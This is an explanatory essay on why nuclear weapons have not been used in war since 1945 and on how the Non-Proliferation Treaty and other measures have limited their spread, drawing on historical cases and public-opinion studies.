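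Tracking the ozone layer's recovery takes decades of measurements, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO has warned that the ability to do this is disappearing. When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed new stations for regions that have few, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on how to run them or on measures against illegal trade. They also considered HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose measured emissions don't match what countries report, and agreed on more research and voluntary data sharing.

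Money was also tighter. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million in unspent money carried over. This is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate. The money has to help developing countries finish phasing out HCFCs while they begin to cut HFCs.

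## Why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a second on Nagasaki on 9 August. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since then, although nine now have them: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. Their restraint does not rest on a treaty like the Montreal Protocol. None of the nine has joined a treaty that bans all use of nuclear weapons, and most plan openly for using them in some circumstances.

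Many informed people expected nuclear weapons to be used in war again. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow wrote that nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (2005) recalled that nobody seemed to find this claim exaggerated.

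Fear of retaliation explains only part of this restraint, because nuclear-armed states have also held back against opponents that had no nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan. Israel did not use nuclear weapons against the Egyptian troops who crossed the Suez Canal in 1973, and Britain did not use them in the Falklands in 1982.

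### Korea, Vietnam and Cuba

In November 1950 Chinese troops entered the Korean War and drove back the American-led forces. President Harry Truman and his advisers had been discussing the atomic bomb on and off since the summer. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald reconstructed these discussions from government records and memoirs in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999). The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, gave military reasons against using the bomb. They had few bombs and wanted to keep them for a war in Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and they thought the bomb would no longer frighten enemies if it was used and failed to decide the battle. A State Department official warned that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster", so world opinion would condemn its use even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombing. When Truman seemed to tell reporters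 that he was considering using it, the British prime minister flew to Washington in alarm.

Truman never completely ruled out using nuclear weapons. In April 1951 his commander in Korea received authority to use them if China launched a major air attack from outside the peninsula. But Truman refused to use them on a large dam on the Yalu River, even after the air force had dropped its biggest conventional bomb on the dam and barely scarred the surface.

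His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, was more willing to use nuclear weapons. By 1953 the United States had over a thousand bombs, including small ones for the battlefield, and Eisenhower told his advisers to treat them as simply another weapon. In May his National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic and other weapons if the peace talks collapsed. A few weeks later China agreed to acceptable terms, so the United States never had to decide whether to carry out the plan. China's decision to end the war was an important reason the United States did not use nuclear weapons in 1953.

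The United States had plenty of nuclear warheads during the Vietnam War but did not use them. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that ports, bridges and airfields would have made suitable targets, and that hitting them might have killed fewer people than the war did. He recalled little fear that Russia or China would reply with nuclear weapons. Officials did worry that China would send troops, and that beating China might then require nuclear weapons. George Ball of the State Department also warned Johnson in 1965 that the world would accuse the United States of using such weapons only against nonwhite people. Early in 1968, when North Vietnamese forces surrounded an American base at Khe Sanh, the US commander in Vietnam set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington quickly shut it down because they feared a leak.

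Richard Nixon came closer to using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, oversaw plans for a massive attack on North Vietnam, code-named Duck Hook. The attack might have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes, and a separate, more secret study examined strikes on the railways from China. Nixon cancelled the attack after huge anti-war protests that October.

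The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was different because both sides had nuclear weapons. American spy planes had found Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy's advisers considered bombing them or invading. Either would have been a conventional attack, but Soviet troops there had dozens of short-range nuclear warheads that the Americans did not know about. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead and announced that he would answer any missile fired from Cuba with a full attack on the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev's government discussed letting its commander in Cuba use the short-range weapons against an invasion, but ordered him not to use them without permission. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

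### Fear of retaliation

Deterrence means that a state refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation to do it more harm than the attack would do it good. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, quote the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought it took only "a little reasoning" to see that an attack which might bring nuclear retaliation was folly. Others thought the weapons alone were not enough, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and a government might hesitate to carry out a threat that would get its own country destroyed. Goddard and Larkin note that the two views lead to different policies. If the harm from retaliation is what matters, a modest arsenal that can survive an attack is sufficient, but if credibility matters more, a state may want smaller weapons that it could plausibly use.

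Deterrence fits the Cuban missile crisis well. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the superpowers held back because both were vulnerable, not because of moral scruples. Whatever they felt about nuclear weapons, both leaders had strong reasons to avoid a war that either country might not survive.

Deterrence explains the Korean case less well. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only in 1949 and could hardly reach the United States. American officials feared at first that expanding the war would bring the Soviets in, but Tannenwald finds that they soon judged Moscow unwilling to risk a world war. In Vietnam, the danger was that the war would escalate in several steps, through China, and the Joint Chiefs thought this danger was smaller than civilian officials did.

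A broader version of the theory includes the fear of setting a precedent. A state that uses a nuclear weapon today may make other states more willing to use one against it later, so even an unchallenged nuclear power would have a selfish reason for restraint. However, Tannenwald found little evidence of this concern in the early 1950s, when it should have mattered most. Schelling, who followed these debates closely, did not recall it as an important consideration during the Korean War either.

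### Few good targets

A simpler possibility is that nuclear weapons were rarely useful. The Joint Chiefs said so in 1950, and in the autumn of 1951 an exercise in Korea called Hudson Harbor showed how hard it was to find large groups of enemy soldiers before they moved. In 1967 four scientists who advised the Pentagon, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, concluded that small nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage in Vietnam. They also concluded that American troops, crowded into a few large bases and ports, would be far better targets if the enemy got such weapons.

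But in Korea, whether officers found suitable targets for the bomb generally depended on whether they wanted to use it. Hardly anyone argued that the United States should refrain despite having good targets. Tannenwald suggests that reluctance also contributed to some of the practical obstacles. American forces were poorly prepared to use atomic weapons on a battlefield partly because Truman had shown little enthusiasm for preparing them.

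During the Vietnam War, some US officials opposed using nuclear weapons for reasons that seem to go beyond doubts about their military usefulness. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military, described some hypothetical nuclear devices to State Department planners. One would have exploded above the battlefield with only conventional effects on the target, and another would have exploded in the United States. The planners opposed them all. Cohen concluded that they objected to any use of a nuclear explosive in war, whatever its effects and wherever it exploded.

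Still, the limited usefulness of nuclear weapons explains a good deal of the restraint, because governments had little temptation to use them. None of the wars that nuclear powers lost threatened their survival, and in the 1991 Gulf War the United States could achieve its aims with conventional bombs. There are few known cases in which a government badly needed a nuclear weapon and chose not to use it.

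### A taboo or a tradition

Tannenwald argues that these material reasons are incomplete without a moral one. In her account, leaders and the public came to believe that using nuclear weapons first was wrong. This belief, which she calls the nuclear taboo, made leaders less likely to use the weapons, partly because they held it themselves and partly because they feared public opinion at home and abroad.

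Some of the best evidence for the taboo comes from people who disliked it. In 1953 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained to the National Security Council about a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. He said that world opinion made it impossible to use an atomic bomb and that the government should try to change this, since it was spending vast sums on weapons it could not use. Dulles was speaking in secret and against his own preference, so he had little reason to exaggerate the taboo's strength. In 1997 Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, insisted that his government had rejected using nuclear weapons in Vietnam because it was militarily undesirable and morally wrong. His account is weaker evidence, because by then that was also the respectable view to have held.

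*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) traces the taboo against using nuclear weapons largely to protest movements, the United Nations and states without such weapons. Small states had the most to gain from it, because they had no other defence against a nuclear attack. The United States resisted the taboo for years because its defence plans relied on nuclear weapons and it wanted to remain free to use them.

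Schelling thought of the restraint as a convention that works as though people had agreed on it. The line between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons provides a clear place to stop, which size does not, because a small nuclear bomb can be weaker than a large conventional one. He saw evidence of a tacit understanding in Soviet spending. Soviet officials claimed in the 1960s that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet they bought expensive aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs and would have been useless in such a war. He also thought the convention grew more valuable with age. In 1964 Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use, as though they were an investment that a president should not throw away.

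In *Taboo or tradition?*, the political scientist T. V. Paul (2010) argues that the non-use of nuclear weapons is a tradition, and that "taboo" is too strong a word for it. People do not discuss breaking a real taboo, but nuclear states have written plans for using these weapons and have considered using them in several crises. Because nuclear weapons are so destructive, a state that used one would badly damage its reputation, and governments have usually decided that using one was not worth that damage. Unlike a taboo, such a tradition can give way when circumstances change.

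The two accounts fit different people. Eisenhower and Nixon had few moral objections of their own, but they weighed the outrage that others would feel, as Paul would expect. McNamara and the officials who heard Cohen's talk came closer to treating nuclear weapons as taboo. So did Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who told the defence secretary in 1990 not even to think about using them in the Gulf. President George H. W. Bush decided that December not to use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. Bush did not have to act on that decision, and he had an overwhelming conventional army, so his case is better evidence of what American leaders believed than of what they would have done under pressure.

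### What the public would accept

If leaders held back because they feared public outrage, it matters whether the public would have been outraged. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* with an experiment on Americans. All respondents read that a nuclear strike on an al-Qaeda base in Syria would have a 90 percent chance of destroying it. According to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, the conventional alternative had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the group. Only about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally effective, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as effective. Those who opposed it seemed to worry mainly that it would set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies.

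Four years later, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) described a harder choice, modelled on the one Truman faced in 1945. In an imaginary war with Iran, the United States could continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. The polling company YouGov showed each respondent one of three versions of the bombing. The table combines figures from The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* and Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*.

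| Alternative to the invasion | Preferred it | Would approve if the president chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional strike, 100,000 civilian deaths | 67% | about 60% |
| Nuclear strike, 100,000 civilian deaths | 55.6% | about 60% |
| Nuclear strike, 2 million civilian deaths | almost half | 59% |

The number of deaths is the same in the first two rows, so the gap between them measures aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. It is about 11 percentage points for preference and close to zero for approval. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the public's commitment to sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". In another version of the survey, respondents could also choose a diplomatic settlement. According to War on the Rocks, 41 percent chose it, but nearly as many still wanted the nuclear strike.

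A larger study using the same scenario, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), found less support for a nuclear strike. Its participants were 2,957 Americans, in roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, who took paid online surveys in the autumn of 2024. The study varied how many soldiers would die if the ground war continued. Support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from about 14 percent when no military deaths were mentioned to 50 percent when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from about 15 to 36 percent. Overall, about 70 percent of choices favoured continuing the ground war. Even with 40,000 American lives at stake, support for the smaller strike was lower than Sagan and Valentino had found with 20,000. The two samples differ, so this does not prove that opinion has changed.

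The same study found that people's choices depended on which options they were offered. Among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, 28 percent preferred it to the ground war. When the researchers added the smaller strike, support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent. Some people who had rejected any nuclear attack now accepted one because 100,000 deaths seemed few compared with 2 million. An adviser could have a similar effect on a president by including one far more destructive option in a list of three.

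Critics doubt that such surveys measure what restrains governments. According to Goddard and Larkin, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran one of the experiments with added questions and information about the laws of war, and found that legal and ethical norms did significantly constrain opinion. In Carpenter's surveys, summarised in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Nuclear Taboo*, 83 percent of Americans consider nuclear use illegal, a share unchanged since 2017. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, suggest that the results differ because ordinary polls ask for a considered opinion, while the experiments put people in a frightening situation and record an emotional response. A president deciding in wartime would face a public more like the people in the experiments.

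Politicians decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but voters influence them. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a country without nuclear weapons, though it had less effect when the question was whether to retaliate. This supports Paul's view more than Tannenwald's. If public disapproval holds leaders back but would weaken once enough soldiers were dying, it is least reliable in wars with heavy casualties, when restraint matters most.

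### Luck and near misses

All these explanations assume that governments decide whether to use their weapons. On several occasions an officer far from the capital could have made that decision, or false information could have forced it.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down and the heat inside was almost unbearable. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, the captain thought that war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm him down. Accounts conflict, however. In Arkhipov's version, the danger came after the submarine had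 surfaced, when American aircraft fired past it and the captain took this for an attack.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very poor. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected no missiles. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

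*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis et al., 2014), a report from Chatham House, a London research institute, reviewed 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. It concluded that the risk had been higher than people generally assumed, and that individuals had prevented disaster several times by using their own judgment, often against procedure.

Others see the same episodes as proof that the safeguards worked. Early-warning systems are supposed to include a person who can question an alert, and Petrov could not have launched anything. In 2006 Russia's mission to the UN said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would even have considered using nuclear weapons on evidence from a single warning system. Governments also learned from their mistakes. The two countries set up a direct communications link in 1963, and the United States fitted many of its weapons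 with electronic locks.

This reply is convincing only if the safeguard would have worked with someone else on duty. Petrov had trained as an engineer, and he later said that his colleagues, who were career soldiers, would have reported an attack. Soviet leaders might still have waited for radar confirmation, but they would have had only minutes. B-59 is more worrying because its crew could physically have fired the torpedo without Moscow's involvement, and Arkhipov could just as easily have sailed on another of his brigade's submarines. Luck surely explains some of the record, though nobody can say how much.

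### Two-sided standoffs and a shared tradition

Much of this record reflects mutual deterrence rather than successful collective action. When two states can destroy each other, each has its own reason not to attack first. Neither has to make a sacrifice for the benefit of the rest of the world, and no third state can spoil the arrangement by free-riding. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position for most of the Cold War. They had to cooperate to manage crises and avoid accidents, but they did not face the problem of the ten states in the model.

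Using a nuclear weapon against a country that has none is closer to a collective-action problem. The user might win a battle or shorten a war, but every state would lose if nuclear weapons became normal. Suppose the tradition of non-use is worth 20 to each of ten states, and one of them would gain 9 by using a weapon. If a single use destroyed the tradition, even a selfish state would refrain, because it would lose 20 to gain 9. If the tradition largely recovered and each state lost only 2, the same state would come out 7 ahead, and the others would bear most of the loss. Schelling wrote that we do not know whether the tradition could have recovered after a breach. That uncertainty probably discourages use, since a tempted leader cannot count on the damage being small.

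The tradition of not using nuclear weapons is easier to maintain than most public goods because few states are able to break it and everyone would notice if they did. But nobody set out to create it in 1950. American leaders gave little thought to future precedents, and the people who pressed them to hold back mostly lived in countries without the bomb. Those countries could not punish the United States with force, but they could withhold political support, which American officials cared about. Collective pressure therefore helps explain the part of the record that deterrence cannot, even though no agreement required restraint.

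### Ukraine, Kashmir and the state of the norm

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested this pressure. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia did badly in the first year of the war. Vladimir Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. He raised the alert level of his nuclear forces within days, and said that September that he was not bluffing. American officials became seriously worried that autumn, when Russian forces were retreating. The United States warned of catastrophic consequences if Russia used a nuclear weapon. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats, and the G20, a group of major economies that includes Russia, declared them inadmissible.

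Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but this is weak evidence for any one of the explanations because each can account for it. American retaliation might have been devastating even without nuclear weapons, Ukrainian troops were too spread out to make good targets, and Putin needed to keep China's support. He may also never have intended to carry out his threats. They probably still had some effect, since Western governments hesitated for months or years before sending tanks and long-range missiles. In November 2024 Russia widened its stated policy to say that it might use nuclear weapons in response to an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support. It has not done so, although Ukraine has since struck targets deep inside Russia, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

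In May 2025 two nuclear-armed states, India and Pakistan, attacked each other directly. After gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan. The two countries exchanged air, drone and artillery attacks for four days, and India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one close to army headquarters. Pakistani officials announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it would take place. A ceasefire followed on 10 May. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said afterwards that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". Nuclear weapons probably gave both governments a reason to stop, but they did not prevent the fighting, and each side may conclude that it can go further next time. Schelling had feared that a military emergency involving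 these two countries might invite "some limited experiment with the weapons".

Views differ on whether the norm is weakening. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* reports that Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco ran an experiment on a representative sample of Russians after the invasion of Ukraine and found that public support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries had stayed stable. *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2026), a much larger comparison, repeats earlier experiments with 13,200 respondents to measure the change, using paired surveys in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. Paul was already pessimistic in 2010 because several nuclear powers had widened the circumstances in which they might strike, for instance to stop a hostile state from getting nuclear weapons.

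Goddard and Larkin are more concerned about technology, because nuclear states are investing in small, accurate weapons that would kill fewer civilians. A strict taboo would forbid the use of nuclear weapons of any size. But if people object mainly to the slaughter of civilians, a weapon that seems to avoid it may look acceptable, and a government could cite the laws of war to defend using it.

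## Limits on the spread and number of nuclear weapons

The tradition of not using nuclear weapons is easier to keep up if few governments have them. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative in the UN talks, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, from mining uranium to running reactors. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the authority was working, and no country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

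The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and controls afterwards. Each proposal left the risk with the other side. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet scientists would have had to stop work and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and even afterwards only the Americans would have known how to make them. In December a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

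The nuclear powers have since accepted only less ambitious agreements. Some limit how many states have nuclear weapons, and others limit how many weapons the largest powers have.

### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that an American president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Four nations had them at the time, and nine have them today.

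The difference between 25 and nine does not measure what governments achieved by acting together. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed. Forecasts like his were also based largely on how many countries would be able to build a bomb, and many of those countries turned out not to want one. *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Moeed Yusuf's review of decades of official and academic forecasts, found that most had exaggerated how fast the weapons would spread.

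The number of countries that showed some interest is a better starting point. The political scientist Philipp Bleek's dataset, *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), counts 31 that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them started one, and ten ended up with deliverable weapons. South Africa later gave its weapons up, which leaves nine. So 21 countries considered the bomb and did not get it. More than 150 others have never seriously considered it.

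The spread has also slowed. Six states had the bomb by 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, and only four more have acquired it in the 56 years since. Over that time the technology became old and many more countries became rich enough to use it, so something must have held them back.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a count that still includes North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. These are the treaty's most important articles.

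| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not give the weapons to anyone or help other states to make them |
| II | All other members may not make or acquire them |
| III | Those other members must accept inspections of their nuclear material |
| IV | Every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes |
| VI | Every member must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament |
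| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests |

The date in Article IX privileges the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament.

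Many of them had a more direct reason to join, because they wanted the bomb only if a rival had it. Suppose two hostile neighbours would each be content if neither had the bomb, and score that outcome as 0 for both. A state that builds alone gets −1, because the expense and foreign disapproval outweigh the advantage. A state that goes without while its neighbour builds gets −10, and if both build, each gets −5. A state that trusts its neighbour to hold back does best to hold back too, since 0 is better than −1. If it expects the neighbour to build, it should also build, since −5 is better than −10. Neither state wants to cheat if the other holds back, so each needs to know what the other is doing.

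Inspectors can tell a state whether its neighbour is building a bomb. Argentina and Brazil had each run nuclear programmes that alarmed the other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency in which each country's experts inspect the other's plants. Inspections alone would not stop a state that wants the bomb for its own sake. If being the only one with the bomb were worth 3 instead of −1, the state would build it even if it fully trusted its neighbour, and only a penalty greater than 3 would stop it.

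The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections under Article III. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts and use cameras and seals to monitor it between visits. They try to notice quickly if roughly enough material for one bomb disappears, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For two decades they looked mainly at what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret programme, partly at a site where they had been inspecting reactors. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples. It is voluntary, but more than 140 states have brought it into force.

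Article IV creates a harder problem, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent. Most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning, so uranium at 60 percent has already had about 99 percent of the work a bomb requires. A member can therefore come very close to a weapon while under inspection, then leave the treaty under Article X and build one.

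Exporting countries have tried to limit the spread of the most sensitive nuclear equipment. In 1974 India exploded a device that used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members, now 48, agree on what they may sell and under what conditions. The group could not control private smugglers. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

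### Why most states have done without the bomb

The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that stopping other countries, whether friends or enemies, from getting the bomb has been a central aim of American strategy since 1945. The United States promised to defend its allies so that they would not need their own nuclear weapons, and threatened to abandon them if they tried to get some. In 1963 it even sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action against China's nuclear programme.

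South Korea is one of the clearest examples of an ally yielding to American pressure. It started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon decided to withdraw a third of the American troops in South Korea, and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned that the purchase would put the alliance at risk, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled it. The Soviet Union sometimes helped to limit the spread of weapons too. In 1977 it told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from several governments stopped the test. But Britain and France built bombs while they were American allies, and during the 1980s Washington tolerated Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

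*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by Nicholas Miller, argues that the threat of economic sanctions deters countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, even though sanctions rarely stop a programme that has already begun. From the late 1970s American law required the government to cut off aid to countries that imported certain nuclear technology. In his account, governments that depended on American trade or protection could see what they would lose, so they did not start a programme. The governments that went ahead had little to lose, so sanctions failed against them, and this makes the overall record of sanctions look worse than it is. The argument is hard to test because a threat that works leaves little evidence. If it is right, though, countries that depended on the United States should have become less likely to start programmes after the threat became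 credible, and data for 1950 to 2000 show that they did.

The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because states choose whether to join. Suppose 90 of 100 states do not want the bomb and join, while the ten that want it stay out and five of them build it. No member would have the bomb and half of the non-members would, even though the treaty had changed nothing. Sweden, for example, had already given up its weapons research when it ratified the NPT in 1970.

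Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's general willingness to commit to treaties and adjusted for it when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple count, but willingness to join treaties isn't the same as a lack of interest in the bomb, so some of the bias may remain. Membership did not stop Iraq, Libya or North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons, but it forced them to do so in secret, which tends to make a programme slower and more expensive.

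Domestic politics may explain why some governments wanted the bomb. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen compares East Asia, where Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all ended up without nuclear weapons, with the Middle East, where several governments pursued them. Leaders whose survival in office depends on exports and foreign investment have good reason to avoid a programme that would frighten investors and trading partners, while leaders who rely on nationalism and a closed economy have less. South Korea only partly fits this pattern. Its government was already promoting exports when it started its programme, though its dependence on trade helps explain why it gave way to pressure to stop.

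Others wanted the bomb and failed to build it. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) and related work, Jacques Hymans found that all seven countries that began serious programmes before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames bad management by rulers such as Saddam Hussein in Iraq, who bullied their scientists, set impossible deadlines and interfered in technical decisions. But the later programmes also faced the suppliers' export controls and the treaty's inspectors, which may explain part of the delay. Libya, for instance, bought thousands of centrifuge parts from Khan's network and never got a working plant out of them.

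These explanations mostly apply to different countries. The great majority never wanted a bomb, so their restraint provides little evidence about collective action. Among the 21 that considered one, the best evidence for outside pressure comes from South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments took real steps towards a weapon and backed down when the United States insisted. That looks like Olson's unequal group, with the United States bearing most of the burden. The NPT made the pressure easier to apply by giving the United States a rule to cite and inspectors to detect violations, and by reassuring the neighbours of states that gave in.

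If American protection accounts for much of the restraint, that restraint may weaken now that allies trust the protection less. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes fraying relations between the United States and its allies. In 2025 Germany and several other European countries expressed interest in nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones, but so far they have not sought nuclear weapons of their own.

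### Waltz and Sagan on whether more would be worse

Limiting the number of nuclear powers is a success only if a larger number would do harm. Kenneth Waltz denied that it would in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that wars start because governments think they can win without unacceptable losses, and that even a few nuclear weapons on the other side are enough to prevent them from thinking so. He concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make war rarer. In 2012 he wrote that an Iranian bomb would probably make the Middle East more stable by balancing Israel's.

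Scott Sagan replied that Waltz was describing ideal governments, whereas real armed forces have habits and interests of their own. Officers tend to favour attacking a rival before it finishes its bomb, as some American generals did in the early 1950s. New nuclear powers may store their weapons where an enemy could destroy them in a surprise attack, which tempts both sides to strike first. They may also build unsafe weapons. Inspectors in Iraq after 1991 found a design for a bomb so unstable that one of them feared it could go off if it fell off a desk.

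If each nuclear power had a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of launching or setting off a weapon by accident, the chance of at least one accident over 50 years would be 36 percent with nine nuclear powers and 71 percent with 25. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but at any fixed rate the danger grows with the number of nuclear states. Waltz's argument therefore holds only if deterrence prevents enough deliberate wars to outweigh the added danger.

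India and Pakistan both tested bombs in 1998. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, and the fighting killed around a thousand soldiers or more. Waltz's theory makes such a war between two nuclear powers very unlikely, and the two countries fought again in 2025. His supporters point out that the Kargil war stayed small, and he may be right that the bomb makes large wars between its owners rarer. But the near misses of the Cold War are strong evidence for Sagan's view, especially since they happened in countries with far more money to spend on safety than most new nuclear powers would have.

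### South Africa, Ukraine and North Korea

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. By the end of the 1980s it had secretly built six. President F. W. de Klerk, who took office in 1989, ordered officials to dismantle them. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but de Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in 1993. The threat that had justified the weapons was already fading when he took office, because the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops, who had fought South African forces in Angola, were leaving that country. De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and many suspect that his government did not want to hand the bombs to its black successors. IAEA inspectors worked through years of production records to check that no uranium was missing. The treaty thus gave South Africa a way to prove that it had disarmed, though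 it did not cause the decision to do so.

Ukraine never built a bomb, but the Soviet Union left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads there when it broke up in 1991, along with a larger number of short-range ones that soon went back to Russia. Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the long-range warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations and American money, and joined the NPT in December 1994. On the same day, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in Budapest promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

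The memorandum contained assurances but no promise to defend Ukraine, and it set no penalty for breaking them. In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer had urged Ukraine to keep the weapons because it might one day need to deter Russia. It is far from certain that Ukraine could have done so, since it would have had to replace the codes, maintain warheads it had not designed and survive for years without Western aid, while Russia had strong reasons to stop it. Even so, other governments can see that Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons and that Russia, one of the states that had promised not to attack it, later did.

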